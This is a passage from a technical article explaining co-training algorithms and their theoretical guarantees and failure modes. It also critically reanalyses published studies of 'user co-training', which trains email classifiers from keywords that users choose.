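| "Tuesday" in the 200 / the other 800 | 80 / 320 | 194 / 206 |
| Weight of "Tuesday" for course pages | 0 | +1.33 |

Correct labels for all 1,000 pages would give "exam" a weight of +1.39. With varied pages, the noise shrinks this weight but it stays positive, and "Tuesday" correctly gets a weight of zero. With near-duplicates, the classifier treats "exam" as strong evidence against a course page and "Tuesday" as evidence for one. It learns little more from the 190 copies than it would from a single labelled page. The rule's precision is 95% in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

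### What later work proved with other conditions

Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't say how good a particular pair of classifiers is. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, gave a limit on the error that a program can calculate from unlabelled data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee of low error with high probability.) Their classifiers may decline to answer, and the bound covers only the examples that they do answer. When the sample is very large, it comes to:

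error on a class ≤ disagreement / (agreement − disagreement)

To bound one classifier's error, the program takes the examples that the other classifier puts in the class and measures how often the two disagree on them. A disagreement rate of 5% gives a bound of 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. A rate of 30% gives a bound of 75%, which is too loose to be useful. Smaller samples and more complicated classifiers also loosen the bound.

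The bound works because, when the views are independent given the label, only the label can make the two classifiers agree more often than chance. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore did not relax any assumptions about the data, including independence, which they described as at best approximately true in practice.

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Consider only the positive examples, and suppose that each classifier is confident about some of them. The data are ε-expanding if, whatever the two confident sets are,

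P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × the smaller of P(both are confident) and P(neither is confident)

This guarantees a supply of examples on which one classifier is confident and can help the other. Without such examples, co-training stalls.

Expansion is a much weaker condition than independence. If page texts and link texts each fall into many clusters, independence requires a course page from any text cluster to be equally likely to have links from any of the positive link clusters. Expansion can hold even if each text cluster goes with only three link clusters, as long as the connections eventually reach the whole class. One labelled page then identifies its own cluster, the next round labels the three clusters connected to it, and later rounds spread outwards from there.

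Balcan and colleagues prove that co-training then reaches any desired error rate ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. This also explains why the algorithm uses repeated rounds. Under independence, one round would be enough, because even a tiny confident set in one view is sufficient to learn nearly the whole class in the other.

In exchange, their proof needs a stronger assumption about the classifiers, which must never be both confident and wrong. Some simple learners meet this condition. For example, if the positive examples fill a rectangle, a learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the positives it has seen, and everything inside will be positive. Naive Bayes is not guaranteed to meet the condition. A later analysis, *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017), uses a graph-based condition that includes independent views as a special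 case.

Wang and Zhou dropped the two views altogether. In their analysis, two different learning algorithms can use the same features, provided that the resulting classifiers differ enough. Say classifier A adds u pseudo-labels to the l original labels, and classifier B retrains on all of them. If a is the limit on A's error and b is the limit on B's error before retraining, B's new limit is:

b + (u/l)(a − d), or zero if this is negative

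Here d is the share of examples on which A and the retrained B disagree. The limit falls if d is greater than a, so B benefits when it still disagrees with A more often than A is wrong. If B has just copied A, d is close to zero and the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

The theorem's conditions are very restrictive, however. They set a minimum and a maximum for l × b. The minimum rises with the number of classifiers the learner can choose from, while the maximum is only about 3.5 even when A may mislabel up to 160 examples. At 95% confidence, l × b can satisfy both limits only if the learner has a single classifier to choose from. The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee, and the experiments are better evidence of whether co-training works.

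In one of these, Wang and Zhou paired a support vector machine separately with a neural network and with naive Bayes, using only the page text of the course data. The neural network initially disagreed with the support vector machine on 1.8% of pages, and naive Bayes on 6.9%. Starting from 12 labels, 50 rounds with the neural network cut the support vector machine's error from 13.7% to 12.3%, while 50 rounds with naive Bayes cut it to 9.7%. The two partners began with similar errors, 13.9% and 13.3%, so naive Bayes probably helped more because it disagreed more often with the support vector machine. The runs with 36 and 60 labels are harder to interpret because naive Bayes was also clearly more accurate than the neural network.

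### Natural and artificial views

Most data don't divide obviously into two views, so a developer may have to invent the split. Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, compared both situations on text. When the features had a natural, independent split, algorithms that used it did better than algorithms that ignored it. When there was no natural split, they found that co-training on a manufactured one "may" still outperform algorithms that don't use a split. According to *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011), the manufactured split could be arbitrary for text represented as a set of words, with some words assigned to one view and the rest to the other.

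If words were independent within a class, as naive Bayes assumes, any arbitrary split of them would produce independent views. In practice, words such as "teaching" and "assistant" tend to occur together, but an arbitrary split might still leave enough independence to be useful. Each view must also remain sufficient, which is easier if a document contains many redundant clues.

Co-training did less well on coreference, the task of deciding which phrases refer to the same thing, where there is no natural split into views. In *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, Ng and Cardie (2003) compared co-training with self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, and with a version of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model. Both alternatives outperformed co-training and were less sensitive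 to their settings. A developer without natural views therefore has reason to try these simpler methods first.

### How co-training fails

The most characteristic failure of co-training is a self-reinforcing error. One classifier confidently mislabels a page, and the other trains on that label and becomes more confident about similar pages. It then gives some of those pages the same wrong label, and the first classifier trains on them, which reinforces its original mistake.

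Balcan and colleagues modelled this process for the case in which the views disagree on a small share η of examples. Their model tracks coverage, the share of positives that the classifiers label positive, and opposite coverage, the share of negatives that they label positive. Each grows by ε × its current value × the share still uncovered, plus η times the growth of the other. The following figures use these equations with ε = 1, η = 0.01, equal numbers of positives and negatives, and an initial coverage of 5%.

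| Round | Positives labelled positive | Negatives labelled positive | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 0.2% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 56.0% | 1.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 | 96.3% | 5.6% | 95.4% |
| 8 | 100% | 20.5% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 100% | 97.5% | 51.3% |

The errors grow exponentially from the start, but they are too few to matter until the classifiers have found nearly all the positives. After that, few positives remain to be found, but the errors keep spreading. When the classes are balanced, accuracy peaks at the point where the two percentages add up to 100. Balcan and colleagues saw accuracy rise and fall in the same way in simulations on artificial data with noise rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Real classifiers may not spread errors so uniformly, and in Wang and Zhou's experiments accuracy mostly levelled off instead of falling sharply.

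Stopping in time is difficult because finding the peak in accuracy requires labelled test data, and co-training is used when labelled data are scarce. Wang and Zhou suggest measuring how often the classifiers disagree, which requires no labels, and stopping when that rate changes by less than 0.001 over three rounds. In their tests, accuracy at that point was usually close to accuracy after the last round. The rule avoids wasted rounds, but disagreement can also level off when the classifiers have settled on wrong answers. Wang and Zhou note that as two classifiers become more alike, they tend to make the same errors, and combining their predictions then reinforces those errors.

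Class balance can also drift. Blum and Mitchell's algorithm doesn't estimate how common course pages are. The developer sets the proportion through the quotas in step 3, and their ratio of one positive to three negatives was close to the true share of course pages, 22%. If the quotas had been one of each, 30 rounds could have produced a training set with 63 positives and 69 negatives. The naive Bayes threshold, which depends on the class shares, would then have been 0.09 instead of 1.27, and the classifier would have labelled far too many pages as course pages.

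Quotas cause more trouble when a class is rare. If only 1% of pages were course pages, a random pool of 75 would contain none almost half the time, but the algorithm would still have to label at least one page positive. Replacing the quotas with a minimum confidence level would avoid these forced errors, but the class that is easier to recognise would then supply most of the new labels and become increasingly overrepresented in the training set.

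In co-training, a weak classifier can make a strong one less accurate. In a test on chess endgames with 130 labels, Wang and Zhou paired a support vector machine with an error rate of 8.7% and a naive Bayes classifier with an error rate of 18.2%. After 50 rounds, the error rate of naive Bayes had fallen to 12.8%, but that of the support vector machine had risen to 9.0%. This rise is small enough to be due to chance, and with 70 labels the stronger classifier improved slightly, but the weaker one still received nearly all the benefit.

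A weak classifier does more damage to its partner if the partner can copy its mistakes. Wang and Zhou prove that when classifier A's pseudo-labels greatly outnumber the original labels in classifier B's training data, B's error rate approaches A's. Their proof assumes that B can represent whatever rule A has learned, which may be true if both use the same features. In Blum and Mitchell's setting, B uses different features. If these are independent of A's features given the true label, they don't help predict which pages A will mislabel. A's errors then act as random noise, which B can average out, so B may become more accurate than A.

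Finally, the classifiers can agree on a wrong answer. Two classifiers always agree if both call every page a course page, or if both swap the classes. Blum and Mitchell point out that unlabelled data cannot rule out either case, even with fully independent views. Dasgupta and colleagues' bound rules out classifiers that give every page the same label, because it requires agreement on each class separately, but a few labelled examples are still needed to show which class is which.

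Without independence, the two classifiers have more ways to agree on a wrong answer. The course data came from four universities, and a university's name may well appear both on its pages and in the links to them. The classifiers could then learn to separate one university's pages from the rest, and agree almost perfectly without having learned anything about courses. If the three labelled course pages all came from that university, the labels would be consistent with this mistake.

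## The user's feedback as the second classifier

User co-training replaces one of the two classifiers with the user. Users don't want to label hundreds of messages on demand, so a simple program stands in for them. Stumpf and colleagues call it the user feedback classifier and build it only from the words the user marked as important.

The classifier keeps one list of words for each folder. If the user marked "mom" and "love" in one Personal message and "dinner" in another, the Personal list contains all three. To classify a new message, it counts how many words from each list appear in the message and chooses the folder with the most matches. It ignores how common a word is in other folders and any word the user didn't mark.

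The main model trains on messages labelled from these lists, so a user's feedback about one word gives it a batch of whole messages to learn from, including all their other words. After disappointing results with constraints, Stumpf and colleagues chose this approach for their 2008 study because it uses feedback "more aggressively".

### The two published algorithms

The 2008 and 2009 papers give different versions of user co-training, but both follow these steps:

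1. Build the word list for each folder from the user's feedback.
2. Give every unlabelled message a score for each folder.
3. Subtract the message's second-highest folder score from its highest. The difference is the gap.
4. Sort the messages by gap and add the ten with the largest gaps to the main model's training set, each labelled with its highest-scoring folder.
5. Retrain the main model.

The versions differ in how they calculate the folder scores in step 2:

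2009: folder score = number of listed words in the message × main model's probability for the folder

2008: folder score = sum of the user's weights for the listed words in the message

The 2009 version includes the main model's probability because the lists were short and simple counts produced too many ties. A message with one word from each list would score 1 for both folders, and many other messages would share the same gap. The 2009 version also requires the gap to be positive. In both studies, adding more than ten messages made little difference to the results.

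In the 2008 version, the user sets each weight with a slider that runs from 0 ("Do Not Change") to 2 ("Increase a lot!!"). If the user votes for the same word twice, the system doesn't add the weights together. According to the published table of weights, a word that the user adds without moving the slider adds nothing to the folder score.

The 2009 rule is the older of the two. The 2008 paper cites it from a 2007 technical report and calls its own rule a variant. A footnote in the 2008 paper describes the older rule as multiplying the user's score by the probability of the most likely folder. If that means using the same probability for every folder, the rule could not break a tie between folders. The 2009 pseudocode has a separate probability for each folder, which fits the stated purpose better.

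### One message under both rules

Suppose the user has chosen "enron" (weight 1.0) and "stock" (weight 0.8) for Enron News, and "dinner" (weight 1.2) for Personal. An unlabelled message contains all three words. Naive Bayes gives Personal a probability of 0.7 and Enron News 0.3.

| | 2009 rule | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Enron News | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| Score for Personal | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 | 1.2 |
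| Label | Personal | Enron News |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The 2009 rule chooses Personal, as naive Bayes does, while the 2008 rule chooses Enron News because more of the user's words support it. With two words for Enron News and one for Personal, the 2009 rule would choose Enron News only if naive Bayes gave Personal a probability below two-thirds. If the 2008 footnote is right and a single probability of 0.7 multiplies both counts, the scores are 1.4 and 0.7, and the label is Enron News after all.

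However, this message may never enter the training set, because both rules rank messages without competing words higher. If a message contains only "enron" and naive Bayes assigns it to Enron News with a probability of 0.9, its gap is 0.9 under the 2009 rule and 1.0 under the 2008 rule, and either gap is enough to rank it ahead of the first message.

The two rules differ most when naive Bayes strongly favours one label and the user's words favour another. Suppose a message contains "dinner" and no other listed word, and naive Bayes gives it a 99% probability of belonging in Enron News. Both rules label it Personal, but the gap is 0.01 under the 2009 rule and 1.2 under the 2008 rule. The 2009 rule would almost certainly leave the message out, while the 2008 rule might well add it.

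Naive Bayes is often this confident because it treats every word as separate evidence. With folders of equal size, ten words that each have a weight of 0.5 for Enron News give that folder a probability of 99.3%. If the message also contained one listed word for Enron News, it would need about 150 listed words for Personal to change the label. The 2009 rule therefore mostly selects messages on which the user's words and naive Bayes already agree. This protects the main model from careless feedback, but the user can seldom correct a confident mistake.

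### What ten new messages do to the main model

As an invented example, suppose naive Bayes has 20 training messages in each folder, and the user chooses "weekend" as a sign of Personal. The program adds ten messages containing the word and labels them all Personal. In one case, the added messages are about family visits, and eight contain "visit". In the other, they are notices of a weekend server shutdown that all contain "server" and belong in Enron News. A positive weight favours Personal.

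| | Before | Ten family messages | Ten shutdown notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "weekend" | −0.41 | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| Weight of "visit" | +0.69 | +1.90 | +0.29 |
| Weight of "server" | −2.08 | −2.48 | −0.09 |
| Threshold | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

The family messages show the advantage of co-training over a constraint. The user mentioned only "weekend", but the main model also learned more about "visit", and can use that word to recognise personal messages that don't mention a weekend. A constraint on "weekend" would have left the weight of "visit" unchanged.

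A mistake spreads through the shutdown notices in the same way. "Server", previously the best sign of Enron News in the table, now has almost no weight. The weight of "weekend" is the same in both cases, so a program that showed the user only this word would not reveal the damage.

A user who misfiles a message adds one wrong label to the training data, but a user who chooses a bad word can add ten. Because those ten messages were selected for the same word, their errors are likely to be similar and won't average out. In the 2009 experiment, the main model was trained on 50 messages plus at most 11 that the participant had reviewed, so ten pseudo-labels made up at least 14% of its data. Neither algorithm later removes pseudo-labels, though the 2008 program had an Undo button that restored the classifier's previous state.

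### How far this is co-training

In Blum and Mitchell's algorithm, each classifier labels examples for the other. In user co-training, the main model never retrains the user feedback classifier, whose lists change only when the user gives more feedback. Under the 2008 rule the main model has no influence on the pseudo-labels, and under the 2009 rule a confident main model usually outweighs the user, so neither rule gives the user the "equal influence in classification and training" that Stumpf and colleagues describe. The pseudocode for both versions also makes a single pass over the unlabelled messages instead of repeating in rounds.

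The theory allows teaching in one direction. Blum and Mitchell's proof for independent views starts with a weak rule in one view and uses it to train a classifier in the other. The 2008 rule could serve as the weak rule if the main model did not use the listed words and if these words were independent of the rest of the message within each folder. But the main model uses the whole message, including "enron" and "stock", so it can reproduce the user's rule from those words without learning anything from the others.

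The 2009 rule is even further from independence, because naive Bayes is part of the combined score that serves as the second classifier. If naive Bayes is wrong about a message, the combined score is more likely to be wrong too.

Most of the guarantees for co-training therefore don't carry over. The bound that Dasgupta and colleagues calculate from disagreement assumes that only the correct label makes two classifiers agree more often than chance, but here they can agree because they use the same words. The proof by Balcan and colleagues assumes classifiers that are never confidently wrong. It also describes confidence spreading back and forth between the views, which can't happen with fixed word lists.

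Wang and Zhou's analysis fits best because it allows two classifiers to share features. It suggests that the main model benefits if it disagrees with the user feedback classifier more often than that classifier is wrong. Multiplying by the main model's probability then helps only if it reduces the errors in the pseudo-labels by more than it reduces the disagreement. The theorem's conditions are too restrictive to guarantee this for an email program.

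User co-training also resembles two simpler methods, self-training and labelling by a fixed rule. Under the 2009 rule, when a message contains equally many words from each list, naive Bayes chooses the label itself, as in self-training. When all the listed words in a message belong to one folder, the label comes from the user's list, as it would under a fixed rule. The 2008 rule is always a fixed labelling rule, with a limit of ten messages per pass.

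Later research on fixed rules shows what can go wrong when the main model sees the words used to assign its labels. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, studied seed matching, which gives a text the label whose seed words appear in it most often. Seed matching is almost the same as the user feedback classifier, except that it labels every matching text. Across six datasets of news articles, newsgroup messages and film reviews, 11% to 32% of the labels were wrong.

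Dong and colleagues trained BERT, a neural network pre-trained on large amounts of text, on these labels and used its confidence to look for the correct ones. This worked poorly because BERT had learned the seed words and was confident about any text that contained them. When they instead introduced the same proportion of errors at random, its confidence was good at identifying the correct labels. The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number, as Blum and Mitchell's theory would predict.

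To remedy this, they deleted the seed words from the texts before training the classifier that selects the labels. This made the selected labels more accurate and considerably improved the final results. Randomly deleting a large share of the words often worked even better. A user co-training program could likewise train a temporary classifier on messages with the user's words removed and keep only the pseudo-labels that it supports. The main model could then train on the full text, so it could still use the user's words.

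### What the user and the inbox must supply

User co-training needs many unlabelled messages, because selecting the top ten is only useful when there are many more than ten. The 2009 experiment had 371. If only six messages contain a listed word, the 2009 algorithm adds at most those six, because it requires a positive gap. The 2008 pseudocode lacks this condition, so if followed literally it would add four more messages for which every folder scores zero, and label them arbitrarily.

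The chosen words must also separate the folders, which is harder for a small folder than for a large one. The 2009 experiment used 371 messages, 283 from Personal and 88 from Enron News. Suppose a word chosen for Personal occurs in 40% of Personal messages and 10% of Enron News messages. About 113 of the 122 messages that contain it are from Personal, so 93% of the labels based on it are correct. If a word chosen for Enron News occurred in 40% of Enron News messages and 10% of Personal messages, it would appear in about 35 Enron News messages and 28 Personal ones, and only 55% of the labels based on it would be correct.

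In the 2008 study, 31 of the 43 participants discussed keywords in their comments, and many of the 31 worried about finding words that represented one folder and did not appear in others. One wrote that "many of them could show up anywhere".

The lists must cover every folder and enough of the messages in each. In the datasets that Dong and colleagues used, the share of texts containing seed words ranged from 9% for film reviews to 72% for a set of newspaper articles. Email users may cover much less, since they write their lists a few messages at a time. In the think-aloud study, one participant gave keyword feedback on only two messages, so that feedback could cover at most two of the four folders.

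Finally, the user's words must be right more often than the main model where the two disagree. With two folders, either the words or the model must be right, so the words need to be right in more than half of these cases. With more folders, both can be wrong. The words don't have to be more accurate overall, and could still help if they were worse than the main model on easy messages but better on those where it was unsure.

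### Failures built into the selection

A common word can make the second classifier assign much of the inbox to one folder. Suppose the user gives "please" the maximum weight for Personal, and 300 unlabelled messages contain it. If they contain no other listed words, all 300 tie under the 2008 rule, and an irrelevant factor such as inbox order determines which ten the program adds as Personal. Those ten will probably belong in several different folders, so the main model will start to associate ordinary work vocabulary with Personal.

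The batch also makes the folder look more common than it is. The 2008 program began with ten training messages in each of five folders. Adding ten to one folder raises its share of the training data from 20% to 33%, which lowers the naive Bayes threshold for that folder by 0.69, so messages need less evidence to go there. Participants did complain that many messages suddenly changed folders, although Stumpf and colleagues attributed the instability to the small amount of training data.

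A folder with no chosen words cannot receive a pseudo-label based on the user's feedback. Its score is zero under both rules, even if naive Bayes is 99% sure that a message belongs there. If that message contains even one word from another folder's list, the program can only label it with the other folder. If a user has commented only on Personal messages, every new pseudo-label will therefore be Personal.

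Uneven lists cause a milder version of this problem. If the user has chosen 15 words for Enron News and two for Personal, the gap in simple word counts can reach 15 for Enron News but never exceed two for Personal. Blum and Mitchell's algorithm sets a quota for each class, but user co-training takes the ten largest gaps regardless of class. Long messages also have an advantage, because they can contain more of the listed words. A newsletter that mentions six of the user's words will rank above a two-line message that mentions one, even if the short message is a clearer example of its folder.

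Contradictory feedback can stop a constraint solver, but it doesn't stop user co-training. If the user lists "meeting" for both folders with equal weights, the word's effect cancels out under the 2008 rule. Under the 2009 rule, the word adds each folder's probability to that folder's score, which favours whichever folder naive Bayes already scores higher. The program always produces an answer, so the user gets no warning of the conflict.

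### Why the main model can be almost anything

The user's knowledge reaches the main model only as labelled messages, which any supervised learning algorithm can use. The 2009 rule also requires the main model to give a probability for each folder, but the 2008 rule requires nothing from it. The main model doesn't have to use words as features, as long as the user feedback classifier has access to the text.

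Stumpf and colleagues did not report why the rule learner Ripper showed no substantial improvement from ten more messages. One possible reason is that Ripper learns no rules for the most frequent folder, which serves as the default. Words chosen for that folder can change the rules for other folders but can't produce a rule for that folder. Ripper may also assign the same confidence to every message that matches a given rule, which would bring back the ties that the 2009 rule was meant to break.

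The choice of algorithm also matters in ordinary co-training on email. Kiritchenko and Matwin's *Email Classification with Co-Training* found that support vector machines significantly outperformed naive Bayes. There is less evidence for user feedback. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study, up to 2021, that tested which way of updating a model suits which task or architecture.

Several of the same researchers later tied the method to one algorithm in *End-User Feature Labeling via Locally Weighted Logistic Regression* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011). They used people's chosen words in a form of logistic regression that gives more weight to training examples similar to the one it is classifying. In a study where ordinary users could choose any words from the documents, this method made better use of their choices than the other algorithms tested. A developer who can choose the main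 model may therefore do better with one designed for this kind of feedback.

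## The two methods tested on the same email feedback

In 2009, Stumpf and colleagues tested constraint optimisation and user co-training on the same comments, which 13 people had made in the think-aloud study. They ran both methods offline after the study had ended, so no participant saw a classifier respond or could correct a bad result.

The researchers kept only two of the four folders, Personal and Enron News. The other two held too few messages for a useful test, and co-training needs many unfiled messages from every folder. The training set had 50 messages, and participants had reviewed the 11 in the feedback set. The researchers measured accuracy on 371 other messages, of which 283 belonged in Personal and 88 in Enron News.

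Two simpler methods served as comparisons. Label-only training gave naive Bayes the folders that participants had chosen but not their comments. Standard co-training also did not use the comments. It trained two classifiers, one on the email addresses in a message and the other on the words in the subject line and body. In each of ten rounds, the program added to the training data every message that either classifier assigned to a folder with more than 95% confidence.

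The researchers tested both methods separately with feedback on keyword explanations and with feedback on similarity explanations. The table shows mean accuracies, calculated from the individual results in the paper's appendix.

| | Keyword feedback (13 people) | Similarity feedback (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 63.8% | 63.7% |
| Standard co-training | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| Constraints (δ = θ = 0) | 59.0% | 60.9% |
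| User co-training | 76.6% | 68.2% |

User co-training was more accurate than label-only training for 11 of 13 people with keyword feedback and for 7 of 12 with similarity feedback. Stumpf and colleagues tested these differences with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the gains with the losses. The result was p = 0.0057 for keyword feedback, which they call highly significant, and p = 0.2451 for similarity feedback, which is not significant. Both figures match a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would double them, and the keyword result would still pass the usual 5% threshold.

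The paper reports no test comparing user co-training with constraint optimisation. In its appendix, user co-training is more accurate for 12 of 13 people with keyword feedback. With similarity feedback, it is more accurate for eight people, less accurate for three and equally accurate for one.

### What went wrong with constraints and standard co-training

Constraints changed some participants' classifiers by very large amounts in both directions, which the averages don't show. With keyword feedback, constraints raised one participant's classifier from 44% to 79% and lowered two others from 65% to 29% and 30%. Four people's classifiers improved and nine got worse. The margins made little difference to the average, which stayed between 59.0% and 59.4% for all published settings.

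Stumpf and colleagues blamed redundant constraints, feedback on too few words, and constraints that forced the model into bad parameter values. Only the last can explain the biggest losses. Redundant constraints don't change the classifier, and neither does feedback too slight to change a decision, so neither can explain a loss of 36 percentage points. Deleting words the participant had dismissed may also have contributed to the losses, but the paper doesn't report the effect of each type of constraint separately.

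A classifier that is 29% accurate misfiles about 263 of the 371 messages. Only 88 messages belonged in Enron News, so at least 175 of the errors were Personal messages filed under Enron News. These constraints had pushed the classifier so far towards Enron News that it put at least about 62% of all Personal messages there.

The researchers suspected that in standard co-training, two poor classifiers misled each other because neither addresses nor words gave a complete view of a message (a "sufficient" view, in Blum and Mitchell's terms). Replacing Blum and Mitchell's quotas for each class with a confidence threshold may also have let one folder dominate the new labels. Stumpf and colleagues call this change minor and found that thresholds from 90% to 99% gave similar results.

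They found no pattern in the four cases where user co-training did clearly worse than label-only training. One of these used keyword feedback and three used similarity feedback. The worst fell from 65% to 30%, about as far as the worst cases under constraints. The amount of feedback doesn't explain the results either. The participant who commented on only two messages in the keyword block gained 19 points from user co-training, while one who commented on nine gained two points.

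### Comparison with always answering "Personal"

A program that put every message in Personal would have been right 283 times out of 371, or 76.3% of the time. User co-training's average was almost exactly the same with keyword feedback and well below that with similarity feedback. It beat 76.3% for eight of 13 people with keyword feedback and six of 12 with similarity feedback. The paper doesn't make this comparison, which is calculated from the published figures.

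That program would be useless because it would never find a message for Enron News. So an accuracy of 76% means little with these two folders. A classifier could reach it by recognising about three-quarters of the messages in each folder, which would be useful, or by never choosing Enron News. The paper doesn't give a separate accuracy for each folder, so we can't tell how close any of the classifiers came to either extreme.

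This matters most where user co-training seemed to help most. A label-only classifier with 44% accuracy must have filed at least four in ten Personal messages as Enron News, so favouring Personal more would have raised its accuracy. Ten new messages labelled Personal could have caused that shift by making the folder look more common, even if the model had learned nothing from the user's words about which messages belonged there. The gain may still reflect real learning, but overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

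### Three baselines shared by 13 people

The label-only results take only three values. In the keyword feedback column, four people's classifiers scored 44%, five scored 65% and four scored 82%. The similarity feedback column has the same three scores, but nobody has the same score in both columns. The researchers most likely divided the messages into three fixed sets and rotated them among the three kinds of explanation. The label-only score would then depend on the set of messages and very little on the person. One participant commented on ten messages and another on three, yet both have a label-only score of 44%.

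Grouping the keyword results by these scores gives a different picture from the overall averages.

| Label-only accuracy | People | Mean with constraints | Mean with user co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 4 | 55% | 76% |
| 65% | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| 82% | 4 | 72% | 83% |

About three-quarters of the total gain from user co-training came from the four people in the first row. The other nine gained about four points on average. Stumpf and colleagues noticed that user co-training helped most where label corrections alone worked badly, and suggested that rich feedback can make up for a lack of training data. That is plausible, but all four people probably had the same unlucky set of messages, so they count as only one case of a bad starting point. Even constraints improved on label-only training for those four.

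With similarity feedback, user co-training raised the average from 44% to 63.5% in the group with the weakest baseline and lowered it from 65% to 57.5% in the middle group. It added only one or two percentage points in the strongest group.

The Wilcoxon test treats each participant's result as independent. If the baselines came from three sets of messages, a chance quirk in one set affected four or five people at once, and the p-value of 0.0057 makes the result look more secure than it is. The results are still partly independent, because participants chose their own words. A sounder test would have given each person a different random selection of training messages.

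### Other differences between the two methods

User co-training used unlabelled messages, while constraint optimisation used none. These messages came from the evaluation set, so user co-training had access to the text of the 371 messages on which the researchers then measured accuracy. It did not have their correct folders, and the ten messages it added make up less than 3% of the set. Some of the gap may still come from these extra messages rather than from how each method uses a comment.

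The methods also used different parts of the feedback. Constraint optimisation deleted the words participants had removed or made less important, while user co-training built its lists only from words participants had marked as important. If people were better at naming good words than at spotting bad ones, user co-training used the more accurate part of the feedback.

Stumpf and colleagues argue that the gain was not due to co-training in general, because standard co-training did slightly worse than label-only training. But their standard version differed from user co-training in its features, the number of rounds and the number of messages added. A closer control would have trained naive Bayes on the ten messages it classified most confidently. Comparing this with user co-training would have shown what the participants' words contributed.

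The researchers do not claim that user co-training will always do better. They say constraints remain a feasible alternative because there are so many learning algorithms and so many ways to write the constraints. In their view, user co-training can work when its assumptions hold. The experiment supports that view and the narrower finding that this set of constraints did badly on naive Bayes with this feedback. It doesn't establish how a soft constraint would have performed, since contrary evidence could not override any of the constraints tested.

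### User co-training in a live program

The 2009 paper called for tests in real situations. Stumpf and colleagues had already run a test closer to real use in 2008, before the older offline results appeared in a journal. They gave 43 students an email program that used user co-training and updated its predictions as the students worked. They used 1,151 Enron messages. The classifier started with 50 of them, ten in each of five folders, and the students had 40 minutes to work through another 50. The remaining 1,051 were for testing. Data corruption destroyed 13 of the logs, so the accuracy results cover 30 people.

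For each student, the researchers trained three classifiers. The baseline used the messages the student had filed, but with the folders the original Enron employees had chosen. The folder-feedback version used the student's own folders. The rich-feedback version added the student's changes to keywords. The students chose the same folder as the original owner only 64.2% of the time, so the baseline had much better labels than the other two.

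Rich feedback beat the baseline for 60% of the participants. Individual changes ranged from −46 to +54 percentage points. Rich feedback also beat folder feedback for 60%, though not the same people. Those changes ranged from −47 to +45 points. The second comparison is fairer because both classifiers learned from the same imperfect labels.

Mean accuracy changed little. It was 28.8% for the baseline, 28.2% for folder feedback and 30.1% for rich feedback, calculated from the published results for the 30 people. The largest loss was for a student whose accuracy fell from 55.9% to 10.1%, even though the student had filed 92.3% of messages correctly. Knowing where messages belong is evidently not enough to choose words that help a classifier.

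Stumpf and colleagues found that rich feedback worked better for students who spent longer between filing messages or changed more folder assignments. They conclude that taking care over feedback made it more effective. Changing the folder also displayed the new folder's keywords, so students who made more changes may have learned more about how the program worked.

The researchers then measured accuracy as the classifier received more training messages, all labelled with the correct folders. Accuracy swung wildly until about 70 examples, then rose steadily. In one case, the classifier recognised many messages from the Systems folder after 50 examples and almost none after 51. Some of the early swings are an artefact of the first 50 messages arriving one folder at a time, but that order doesn't explain the drop at the 51st message. Every participant's classifier went through a similar unstable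 period.

This instability makes individual gains and losses hard to interpret. If a single correct label can wipe out a folder, a 50-point change after someone's feedback is weak evidence of how good that feedback was. The same problem may explain the three baselines in the 2009 experiment, which also trained on just over 50 messages. But the two experiments used different numbers of folders, so accuracy may settle at a different point in each.

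### What the students noticed

The program highlighted a message in red whenever its predicted folder changed. Twelve of the 43 students complained that small adjustments changed too much, an effect the researchers called the "wall of red". One wrote: "A small change swung most of the inbox emails to a given folder." Another 16 complained that the program learned too little from what they told it.

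Both complaints are consistent with a classifier that is unstable and learns from a student's words only through the ten messages it adds for those words. The student might see no change in the message at hand but dozens of changes elsewhere.

Students were more likely to press Undo when a change had moved many messages to wrong folders, but they undid only 1.32% of their changes to keywords. Seven asked for better ways to make the program unlearn something. Fifteen wanted to know more about how it worked, and a common request was a master list of each folder's keywords and their importance. Such a list could have shown them that a word already counted towards the folder they intended, or that it counted towards another.

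On average, the students rated the program near the middle of the scale for effort, frustration and ease of feedback. The study had no group using constraints, so it doesn't show whether people would have felt that method followed their feedback more closely. It does show that accuracy on test messages is only part of the comparison. People may stop using a method that improves average accuracy but moves half the inbox after each remark.

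### A later method that uses neither approach

In 2011, Wong and colleagues in the same group developed a form of locally weighted logistic regression that did not need unlabelled messages. They wanted to measure how much the words people choose add when a program has only a few labelled examples. They also wanted a method that could withstand noisy and inconsistent choices, and whose settings a developer could choose before anyone used the program. Constraints had done poorly on both requirements in 2009.

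The algorithm fits a separate regression for each new text, and the user's words help to determine which training examples count as similar to it. Each word in the new text has a value, which is higher if the word is frequent there and rare in other texts. For each training example, the program calculates:

match = total value of words chosen for the example's topic − (total value of words chosen for other topics) / (number of topics − 1)

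Suppose there are four topics, and a new message contains "sale" with a value of 0.5 and "disk" with a value of 0.2. The user has chosen "sale" for Things For Sale and "disk" for Computers. Training examples about things for sale get a match of 0.5 − 0.2/3, or 0.43. Those about computers get 0.2 − 0.5/3, or 0.03, and those about the other two topics get −0.23. A higher match brings an example closer to the message and gives it more weight when the program fits the regression.

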